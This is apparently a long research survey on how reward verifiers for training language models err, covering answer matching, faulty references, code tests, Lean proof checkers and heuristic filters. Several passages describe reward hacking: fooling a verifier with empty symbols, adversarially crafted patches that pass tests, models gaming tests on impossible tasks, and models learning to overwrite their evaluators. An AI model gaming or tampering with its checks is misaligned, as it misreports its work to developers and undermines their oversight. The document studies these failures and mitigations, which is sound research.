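The type of verifier also matters. The fine-tuned verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which gives an attacker more text to influence. When the researchers replaced it with xVerify-3B, a trained verifier that outputs only the verdict, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training. In direct attacks, empty symbols such as "{" fooled xVerify-3B 0.2% of the time and the off-the-shelf model 23.6% of the time, even though training with the off-the-shelf model had shown no hacking. The researchers suspect that the model they trained was too weak to discover the trick, so the same hybrid might not be safe for training a stronger model.

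The verifier in *TinyV* also gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. It is another 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 159,000 examples, and it checks only answers that Prime Verifier has rejected. Using it to train Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on the hard-to-verify benchmark from 58.6% to 68.7% and added 6% overhead to training. On ordinary benchmarks, accuracy changed by about a point in either direction, rising from 72.4% to 73.4% on MATH and falling from 44.6% to 43.4% on a set of contest problems. The team chose training questions known to produce false negatives, so gains on a typical dataset would probably be smaller.

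Tao and colleagues combine the two sources differently and don't let a model overturn the rule. Their method, HERO, uses the rule to sort outputs into passes and failures, then uses a learned reward model to rank the outputs within each set. If $s$ is an output's reward-model score, rescaled so that the lowest in its set is 0 and the highest is 1, the reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the output fails the rule,} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if it passes.} \end{cases}$$

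If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, for instance, answers the rule rejects receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and answers it accepts receive rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. A correct answer that the rule rejects can then receive a higher reward than other rejected answers, but never as high as an accepted one. The team reported that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 66.3 on hard-to-verify problems after training with the combined reward, compared with 57.1 with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

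HERO also provides a training signal when every output for a prompt fails, where pass-or-fail rewards provide none. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it would scale even small differences within such a group up to full-sized advantages. The reward model's scores alone would determine what the trained model learns from those prompts.

*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) describes a system whose rules can also abstain. The system collects a verifier's recurring errors on 5,000 labelled examples, and a language model proposes rules to correct them. Each rule becomes a small program that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and the system adopts it only if it makes no direct errors when rerun on the examples. One rule accepts the torque "6.79" for the reference "6.79 Nm" when the question specifies newton metres. If every rule abstains, a language model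 decides.

AutoVerifier reached an average accuracy of 93.05% on four verification benchmarks, compared with 91.29% for the same language model and prompt without the rules and 65.80% for Math-Verify. The rules decided 32.13% of cases without a model call, and all of those verdicts matched the benchmark labels. The rules that caught invalid or conflicting outputs contributed most to the accuracy. The rules might also help against tricks like "{", because answers they reject outright never reach the language model, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the system as a reward in training.

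Some disagreements can't be settled by better matching because the criterion is unclear. Zhao and colleagues give the example of $1 + 3.14$ and $1 + \pi$, which are different in an exact calculation but may be interchangeable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. They examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between AutoVerifier and the labels and attributed 53 to ambiguity or faulty annotation.

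### When the reference is wrong

If the reference is wrong, even a perfect comparison passes wrong answers and fails right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) consider this harder to fix than a faulty comparison, which engineers can often repair, because correcting references takes expert work on every item. They checked 600 items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries, and had to correct 372 of them, or 62%. Models trained on the original items were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

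A reference can also be correct but incomplete. If a question asks for a prime factor of 15 and the key contains only 3, a model that answers 5 will be marked wrong. Zhu and Kang found this fault in a maths dataset of supposedly wrong answers, which earlier researchers had used to suggest that models learn almost as well from wrong references as from right ones. They removed 16.4% of the answers because they were actually right. Missing alternatives in the key affected 9.0% of the dataset, and weak comparison accounted for much of the rest. After the removal, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

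The harm from a wrong reference answer depends on whether the model ever produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference "inactive" if the model never produces it. Every output then fails, so the prompt provides no training signal for GRPO. An "active" wrong reference matches a mistake the model sometimes makes, so training rewards that mistake. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's maths experiment came from the same model they then trained, which makes active errors likely.

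Yang and colleagues also tried to repair references during training. After an initial period, their method replaces a reference with the model's own most common answer if that answer has usually been the most common one so far and the share of outputs agreeing on the majority answer has been rising. In one experiment, they replaced half of the references for 800 problems with strings the model was unlikely to produce. Accuracy averaged 36.1% on six maths benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 44.9% with the repairs. However, the method can't tell a correct consensus from a shared mistake, and the paper's theoretical argument relies on the assumption that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference. Finding the most common answer also requires answer matching, since 1/2 and 0.5 would otherwise count as different answers.

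### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Even when the reference is correct and the comparison is perfect, a solution with wrong reasoning can pass. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for the final answer alone. They sorted the solutions that reached the correct answer through unsound reasoning into six types.

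| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checks $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that the rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the correct $x$ = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the question needs | 18 |
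| Outcome irrelevance | Finds $x$ = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

As with the division problem in the first section, these solutions are false positives only if the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, for example when training a model to write proofs or teach students. *From Accuracy to Robustness* evaluated only the answers, so its 99% precision doesn't measure how often the reasoning was sound.

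Flawed reasoning matters even to a designer who cares only about answers, because training is supposed to help the model with new problems, where striking out digits will usually fail. The six types aren't equally bad in this respect. Guessing a rule from three cases is a poor proof but often a good way to find an answer, while a Miracle Step contains no method the model could reuse.

Mang and colleagues suspect that Miracle Steps come partly from memory. They had the model answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other types. Lucky guessing can't easily explain such rates. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. They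 acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation, and the model might be narrowing down the answer in some other way.

Sampling more solutions doesn't stop flawed ones from passing an answer check. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found right answers with flawed working across different models, datasets and sampling methods. The flaws especially inflated pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. When generating training data, drawing 30 solutions to a hard problem instead of eight gives the model more chances to find a sound solution, but also more chances to reach the answer by luck, and an answer check passes both.

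Stronger models made these errors too, at least in 2025. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had unsound working. On these questions, the working was unsound in 4 of the 29 correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12 of the 25 from its o4-mini. Because the questions were chosen to provoke such errors, the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

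To reward the working as well as the answer, the team trained a model to score each solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. Using this score instead of the answer check reduced Miracle Steps from 175 to 50 (71%). Solutions with an error that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer working, where small slips are more likely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and judged the final solutions, so the same weaknesses could affect both, although a comparison with human experts found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

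## Running code against tests and proofs through a checker

Answer matching in mathematics checks only the final answer, while a verifier can run a whole program and observe what it does, or check every step of a formal proof. Neither of these checks depends on how the model wrote its answer, so most of the formatting problems of answer matching disappear. But the tests may not cover everything the task requires, and the formal statement may not express what its author intended.

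### From a program to a label

A verifier runs model-written code in a sandbox, often a container with its own files. The verifier creates a new container for each attempt and deletes it afterward. It usually blocks network access and stops any program that exceeds its limits, such as ten seconds of running time or one gigabyte of memory.

For a short function, the verifier calls it with chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. In larger tasks, the model edits an existing software project, and the edit is called a patch. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, each task includes the developers' own patch as a reference, a container holding the project as it was before that change, a set of hidden tests, and two lists of the tests that count. The first list has tests that fail before the change and should pass after it, the second has tests that already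 pass and should keep passing, and a patch must pass both. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, on an earlier benchmark of 500 tasks from real GitHub issues, explains that the first list shows whether the patch solves the issue and the second whether it has broken anything else.

Hidden tests are tests the model can't see while it works. Visible tests help the model understand the task and find its own mistakes, but it can also write code that works only on those tests. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) compared verifiers on 100 wrong programs for simple tasks. A verifier that accepted correct printed output as proof of a correct answer passed 55 of them. When the function had to return the right value, 26 passed, and when Ray added hidden tests, none did. Ray wrote the programs to exploit these weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often models produce such code.

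When the run ends, the verifier turns the result into a label.

| How the run ends | Usual label | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Every test finishes with the expected result | Pass | The program is wrong on inputs that no test uses |
| A result differs from the expected one | Fail | The test demands something the task didn't ask for |
| The program raises an error | Fail | The sandbox lacks a library the program needs |
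| The program exceeds the time or memory limit | Fail | The program is correct but slow, or the machine is busy |
| The test software crashes or returns no result | None | The run says nothing about the program |

The most troublesome faults produce labels that look normal. Rajan (2026) found one in the pipeline used for *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. If a patch didn't fit the project's files exactly, a script applied the parts that fitted, dropped the rest, and ran the tests without reporting an error. The label then described a program the model hadn't written. Rajan changed the script to stop with an error unless the whole patch applies.

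### A wrong program that passes

Suppose the task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a wrong solution by ChatGPT that passed every test in HumanEval. A simplified version is:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = [x for x in a if x in b]
    return list(set(sorted(shared)))
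```

The function sorts the shared elements and then converts them to a set to remove duplicates. A Python set doesn't keep its elements in order, so the sorting may be lost. The last line should have removed the duplicates before sorting.

| Inputs | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
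| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three rows use inputs from HumanEval, and the function passes them by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots. The numbers 0 to 7 go into the slots in order, but 8 wraps round to the first slot and is listed before 1 and 6. None of these tests has 8 among the shared elements, so none reveals the mistake.

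Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. Here the first three tests run every line of the function, so line coverage is 100%, but they miss the bug. Mutation testing is a stricter measure that makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and counts how many of the faulty versions the tests catch.

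Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to add the missing tests automatically. ChatGPT wrote initial inputs for each problem, and a program made many more by altering them, such as by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs. They also wrote conditions that valid inputs must meet, because a correct program can fail a test whose input the task doesn't allow. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.

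On the larger suite, the measured success rates of 26 models fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now scored higher than ChatGPT. The new tests also exposed errors in HumanEval's reference solutions, 11% of which were wrong, according to Gupta and Joshi.

### Why tests accept too much

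Valid tests accept every correct program, regardless of how it is written, but they catch a wrong program only if they include an input that it gets wrong. Weak tests therefore mostly produce false positives, whereas answer matching mostly produces false negatives by rejecting right answers written in an unfamiliar form.

A simple calculation shows how many tests it takes to catch a bug. If a program is wrong on a share $q$ of possible inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ independent random tests is

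$$(1-q)^n.$$

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has an 86% chance of passing three random tests, but only a 0.5% chance of passing 105. If it is wrong on one input in a thousand, it still has a 90% chance of passing all 105. People who write tests choose difficult inputs, so a good suite catches more wrong programs than these figures imply. But once the suite is fixed, a wrong program that passes it will pass every time the model writes it.

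Tests can also reject correct programs if they check details that the task never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Adding tests can introduce the same fault. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a team that strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of them because those tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch.

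### Does training on leaky tests harm the model?

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this directly using MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. EvalPlus provides a second set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks in two ways, rewarding programs for passing the original tests in one arm and the EvalPlus tests in the other. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, writing down the design and the criteria for success before seeing the results.

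Both arms then attempted 292 tasks that neither had trained on, all scored with the EvalPlus tests. The arm trained on the stronger tests did better by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points from training on the original tests, and the upper bound on that loss was 0.75. The original tests inflated the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher in the arm that used them.

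To find out which programs had received the extra reward, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the EvalPlus tests. Of these, 47.57% were wrong code, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In many other cases, the stronger tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, or expected a different convention. Some programs had run out of time or memory. The share classified as wrong code had been 68.84% under the first set of rules, and it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests. Unlike the main comparison, this audit was exploratory.

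Zhang found little sign that rewarding so much wrong code taught the model bad habits. The share of rewarded programs that passed only the original tests did not grow, and the models already made the same characteristic mistakes before training. GRPO may partly explain this, since it rewards all the passing programs in a group equally and favours wrong ones only when no correct one passes. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, all the passing programs failed the stronger tests.

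The two arms differed only in their tests, so the experiment is good evidence of the tests' effect. It can't rule out a small loss, because five seeds are too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Both arms improved by less than three points on the held-out tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been more than a quarter of the gain. About 1.4% of the programs that passed the stronger tests failed the original ones, because neither suite includes all of the other's tests.

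Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and confirmed that 45.37% and 62.78% of the suspect programs, respectively, were wrong. Zhang also found no growth in the share of suspect programs in longer runs of 800 steps with these two models, although a rise of about four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. All three models are small and the tasks are short. Zhang did not test a stronger model on a longer task, where it would have more opportunities to find and exploit a gap in the tests.

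The experiment also produced a way to find leaky tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. This predicted where the problem would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. A developer still needs a stronger test suite, but only has to run it on a small sample.

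### Wrong patches in larger projects

Larger software projects leave more behaviour untested. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, its tests and part of the reference patch. The model tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the reference on further inputs. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

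The paper's first version reported the figure as 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi still cite it as 28.5%. But Rajan compared the supposedly wrong patches with the reference and found that, on three of the original 14 tasks, they were the real fix. The share rose to 57.8% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, so the result depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, since an issue may have several valid solutions. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs the issue describes, the shares fell to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Seeing part of the reference also helped the attacker, and a model in training wouldn't have that advantage. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks by the broader measure. The 49 tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

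These figures describe what the tests allow when a model tries to fool them. Rajan examined what they let through in normal use, using the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had kept 5,016 recorded attempts at tasks because the resulting patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches, and 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on an input described in the issue. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes and the other differences to be harmless or unclear. The share of wrong fixes was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third, released in October 2026. No person checked these judgements. When two different models reviewed the first set, the share was 6.4% counting only the fixes that both judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either judged wrong.

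Audits of benchmark results have found higher rates. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) wrote new tests after seeing each attempt, to target its particular weaknesses. A new test counted only if it checked something the task required and the reference solution passed it. Across five benchmarks, 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts by leading models failed such a test.

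The share of passing attempts judged wrong depends heavily on what counts as wrong. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts, whereas Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches as wrong, or 0.9%. The two audits used different models and attempts, but their findings about how the programs behaved may be similar. Rajan found that 542 of the patches, about 40%, differed from the reference on a stated requirement, and then used three model reviews to decide whether the difference mattered. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. The true share probably lies between the two figures, and finding it would require humans to review the disputed cases.

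Repairing a benchmark helps but doesn't remove every flaw. An automated audit of the original SWE-Bench Pro flagged 387 of its 731 tasks, and engineers revised them for version 2. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

### When models aim at the tests

When incorrect code passes the tests, the model has often attempted the task and made a mistake that the tests missed. Models sometimes also write code that satisfies the tests without doing the task, or change the tests if they have access to them. Gupta and Joshi report rates of such behaviour between 0% and 22.3% across 13 frontier models, on tasks where a script graded an agent's use of tools. Better-protected graders cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed.

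Models game tests more often when a task has no honest solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed the tests on 37.5% of deliberately impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview was told not to game the tests, its rate fell to 20.0%. These rates can't be carried over to ordinary tasks, which a model can also pass by solving the problem, but they matter for training data because a faulty test can make a task impossible without the task's author knowing.

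Training can make tampering with the verifier much more common. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the software that tested them. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. In a similar experiment by Wu and Tang, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up tampering with its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. This is far worse than the leaky tests in Zhang's experiment, because a model that can change the verifier can use the same method on every task, whereas a wrong program had to get past each task's tests separately.

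Developers can prevent much of this by keeping the tests out of the model's container and running them afterwards in a fresh one. They can also discard suspicious attempts. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a model on tasks the model had proposed itself. It excluded from the training data any coding attempt that tried to open a hidden file or repeated hidden content, even if the attempt passed.

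### Proof checkers

A proof checker removes the main weakness of tests, because a proof covers every case. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is the most common checker in this research. Given a theorem written as a formal statement and a proof of it, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and definitions. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, barring the unlikely event of a bug in Lean. However, the kernel can't check whether the formal statement correctly translates the original problem.

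To formalize the claim that $(a-b)+b=a$ for all whole numbers $a$ and $b$, a translator might declare $a$ and $b$ as Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0. Subtraction on these numbers stops at 0, so $2-3=0$ and $(2-3)+3=3$, not 2. The formal statement is false even though the original is true, and every attempt to prove it will fail. The same convention can make a false claim true. The claim $a-b\ge 0$ is false for ordinary integers when $a<b$, but it always holds for Lean's natural numbers.

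*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) searched for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collection separately. Many of the warnings are harmless, such as those about a division that is safe for a reason the checks couldn't detect. For 398 of them, Lean could confirm a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of these confirmed defects came from files in one collection, ProverBench, that declared statements as axioms, which a model could cite instead of proving anything.

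Other faults show up only when someone compares the formal statement with the original. One translation kept an inequality but dropped the part of the question asking when the two sides are equal, which left an easier problem. Another contained contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove that theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe an AI system, Aristotle, that solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

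Translation errors can make a model's measured success too low or too high. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one model solved three of them and another solved two. When the team tested models on a corrected version of ProofNet, another of the collections, scores fell because some of the original statements had been too easy.

For important results, people check the statement by hand. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a long proof in quantum complexity theory. The team and one of the original paper's authors then traced the main theorem through all its definitions to make sure it had not become weaker or gained extra assumptions. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) instead labels each entry with what its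 proof establishes. It lists 20 entries that prove less than the textbook theorems they are named after. In 11 of these, the conclusion is already part of the assumptions.

Such careful checking is hard to do for thousands of training problems, and how much that matters depends on what the developer is training. A model that learns to write Lean proofs can still learn from a valid proof of the wrong theorem, provided the theorem isn't trivial. But if the developer uses Lean to decide whether an ordinary written answer is right, every translation mistake can become a wrong label. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, with a precision of 84.5%. Simple answer matching often achieves 99%, so the system was much less precise even though the kernel had checked every proof.

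## Format, length and other heuristic filters

Answer keys, test suites and proof checkers all test something close to the intended criterion. Developers also use heuristic filters, which are simpler and check only surface properties that usually accompany an acceptable output but don't make it acceptable. For example, a reply that repeats one line forty times is almost always bad, and a program can detect the repetition without a definition of a good reply.

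The table gives a typical rule for six common filters, with made-up thresholds, and a good output that each one rejects.

| Filter | Typical rule | Good output that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Required tags | The reasoning must sit between an opening and a closing tag | A correct solution without the closing tag |
| Length bounds | Between 20 and 500 words | "Paris", when the user asks for the capital of France |
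| Repetition | At most 30% of four-word sequences may occur more than once | A song with a chorus |
| Language consistency | Every word must be in the user's language | An English explanation that quotes a French sentence |
| Refusal phrases | The opening must not contain "I can't" or "I'm sorry" | A condolence letter that begins "I'm sorry for your loss" |
| Contradiction patterns | No statement may appear together with its negation | A proof by contradiction |

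A fluent wrong answer of normal length can pass all six filters, so they are better at removing junk than at picking the best outputs.

Contradictions are especially hard to detect by pattern matching. A script that searches for a sentence and its negation will miss "the shop opens at nine" followed by "nobody can get in before noon".

Refusals vary in wording, which makes them hard to detect by matching fixed phrases. The detector in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* searches the first 400 characters of a response for phrases such as "I can't", "I won't" and "I'm sorry". It would wrongly count a review that opens "I can't recommend this novel enough" as a refusal, along with a response that opens "I'm sorry" and then gives dangerous instructions. It would miss a reply that declines with "That is a question for your doctor". The researchers used the detector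 to measure how often a trained model refused, and they caution that it doesn't show whether a response was safe.

### Rewards for format and language

A developer can also use a filter's result as a reward during training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a format reward for putting the reasoning between two tags, so that it can be separated easily from the answer. This reward had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer with the tags earns as much as a right answer without them. On a problem the model can't yet solve, the outputs in a group differ in reward only because of their format, so GRPO reinforces only the format. Once every output has the tags, the format reward no longer affects the advantages.

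DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward because DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, so a 200-word solution with 10 words in another language earns 0.95. DeepSeek found that the reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because it made the reasoning more readable. The company later collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning, mostly in maths and code. It kept only correct outputs and removed those whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

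Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can turn a small difference in the language reward into a large penalty. Suppose all 16 outputs for a problem are correct and well formatted, and 15 earn the full language reward while one earns 0.95. That output's advantage is $-\sqrt{15}$, or about −3.87. A single wrong answer alongside 15 right ones would get the same advantage if the other rewards were equal.

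*Think Natively* (2025) applies a stricter rule, which uses automatic language detection and gives a reward of 0 if both the reasoning and the answer are in the user's language, and −1 otherwise.

Rules against mixing languages can penalise useful reasoning. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English while it solved Chinese versions of the Math500 problems, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. In one case of mixing, the model had used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero, where the Chinese alternatives are more ambiguous. But the same restriction improved accuracy on a set of problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. The team blocked English only during generation, not training, so a model trained with a language reward might adapt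 and lose less accuracy.

Li and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no language reward. They suggest that their sampling method may explain this surprising result. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a smaller share of its text in the other language (0.38% compared with 0.82%), and the reward depends on that share rather than the number of switches.

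A language filter can also change which problems remain in the training data. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks, although their final answers mostly stay in the user's language. A filter on the whole output would therefore discard a larger share of correct solutions to hard problems than to easy ones, and correct solutions to hard problems are already scarce.

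According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), earlier research found that prompting models to reason in a requested language makes the reasoning easier to audit but lowers accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. Checking only the answer's language avoids that loss but gives up some oversight. The answer still needs checking when the model can reason in any language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two models under this condition. On the hardest tasks, one gave fewer than 90% of its answers in the requested language for six of the eight languages tested, and the other for seven.

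### A safety labeller that can abstain

The filters above always return a verdict, even on outputs their designers never considered. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* describes a labeller that can abstain instead. The labeller builds preference pairs that teach a model when to refuse a request.

A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, first fills in ten attributes. Six describe the prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and four describe the response, such as whether it is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules then turn the attributes into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. If two responses to a prompt get different verdicts, the one with the better verdict becomes the chosen response. The process is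 only partly rule-based, because a language model supplies the attributes.

A solver program confirmed that no combination of attributes can trigger two rules with different verdicts. The attributes have 5,120 possible combinations, and no rule applies to 476 of them. One example is a refusal to discuss gambling, which is not on the labeller's list of sensitive topics. In these cases the labeller abstains and the pair gets no label. The researchers started with 481 pairs and dropped 5 for this reason and 11 because both responses got the same verdict.

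The rules can work correctly and still produce a wrong label if the language model misreads the prompt. Suppose a user writes, "For my nursing class, explain why it is dangerous to mix alcohol and sedatives." One response explains the danger and the other refuses. The topic is sensitive, but the user gives an educational reason and doesn't ask how to do anything, so the rules favour the explanation. If the language model wrongly records that the user asked for step-by-step instructions, different rules apply, and they may favour the refusal.

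| Response | Verdict with correct attributes | Verdict with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the danger | Helpful compliance | Harmful compliance |
| Refuses | Unjustified refusal | Justified refusal |
| Chosen response | The explanation | The refusal |

The same error can also make the labeller choose a response when it should abstain. Suppose the user had only asked, "Is it dangerous to mix alcohol and sedatives?" The question gives no educational reason, so no rule should apply to either response, and the labeller should abstain. Because of the error, it would confidently choose the refusal instead.

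The researchers found many errors of this kind when they compared the attributes with the majority view of six human raters. The language model wrongly marked 43 of 182 prompts as asking for step-by-step instructions and never missed one that did. Such an error would not change the label if the prompt also asked for a specific method, because the rules treat both requests the same way. The raters also often disagreed with each other on this attribute. The researchers did not measure how many final labels were wrong.

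Some labels are wrong even when every attribute is correct. If a user asks for dangerous instructions and the response suggests a safe alternative without refusing, the rules label it harmful compliance, because no attribute records whether the information in a response is harmful.

The researchers also compared the labeller with the same language model acting as a judge, and the two disagreed on 93 of 443 pairs. A model trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, while one trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6%. Their refusal rates on toxic prompts barely differed. However, the rule-based labeller had selected the pairs, and the refusal rates come from the phrase detector.

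### Instructions that a program can check

A word limit can be a heuristic filter or a direct check of what the user wants. If the user asks for fewer than 100 words, a 300-word reply has failed, however good it is otherwise. If the user never mentioned length, the same limit is only a guess about what makes a reply useful. An instruction is checkable when a program can test whether a reply follows it, as with "use no commas".

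*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark with 541 prompts and 25 types of checkable instruction, including word counts, required keywords, numbers of bullet points and replies entirely in capitals. Zhou and colleagues avoided instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear. Shi and colleagues list tone among the properties their structural rules check, but they don't explain how the rules check it.

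Checkable instructions still have borderline cases. If the user asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last five words in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type make a simple text comparison fail. IFEval therefore reports a loose score as well as a strict one. The loose check tests eight versions of the response, made by keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version complies.

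The loose check, which can remove a reply's opening line before testing it, creates false positives. If the limit is 100 words and the reply has 105, removing a ten-word opening line leaves 95, so the reply passes. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts by the strict measure and 79.3% by the loose one.

IFEval soon became so easy that it no longer separated strong models. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that models had overfitted to its 25 instruction types. The paper's benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. When it appeared, leading models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although many much smaller models scored over 80% on IFEval.

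Some evaluations combine checkable instructions with heuristic filters. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred language models, scores a response zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, even if it follows every explicit instruction. This catches some replies that follow the instructions but say nothing useful, but it also means that the filters' mistakes affect the score.

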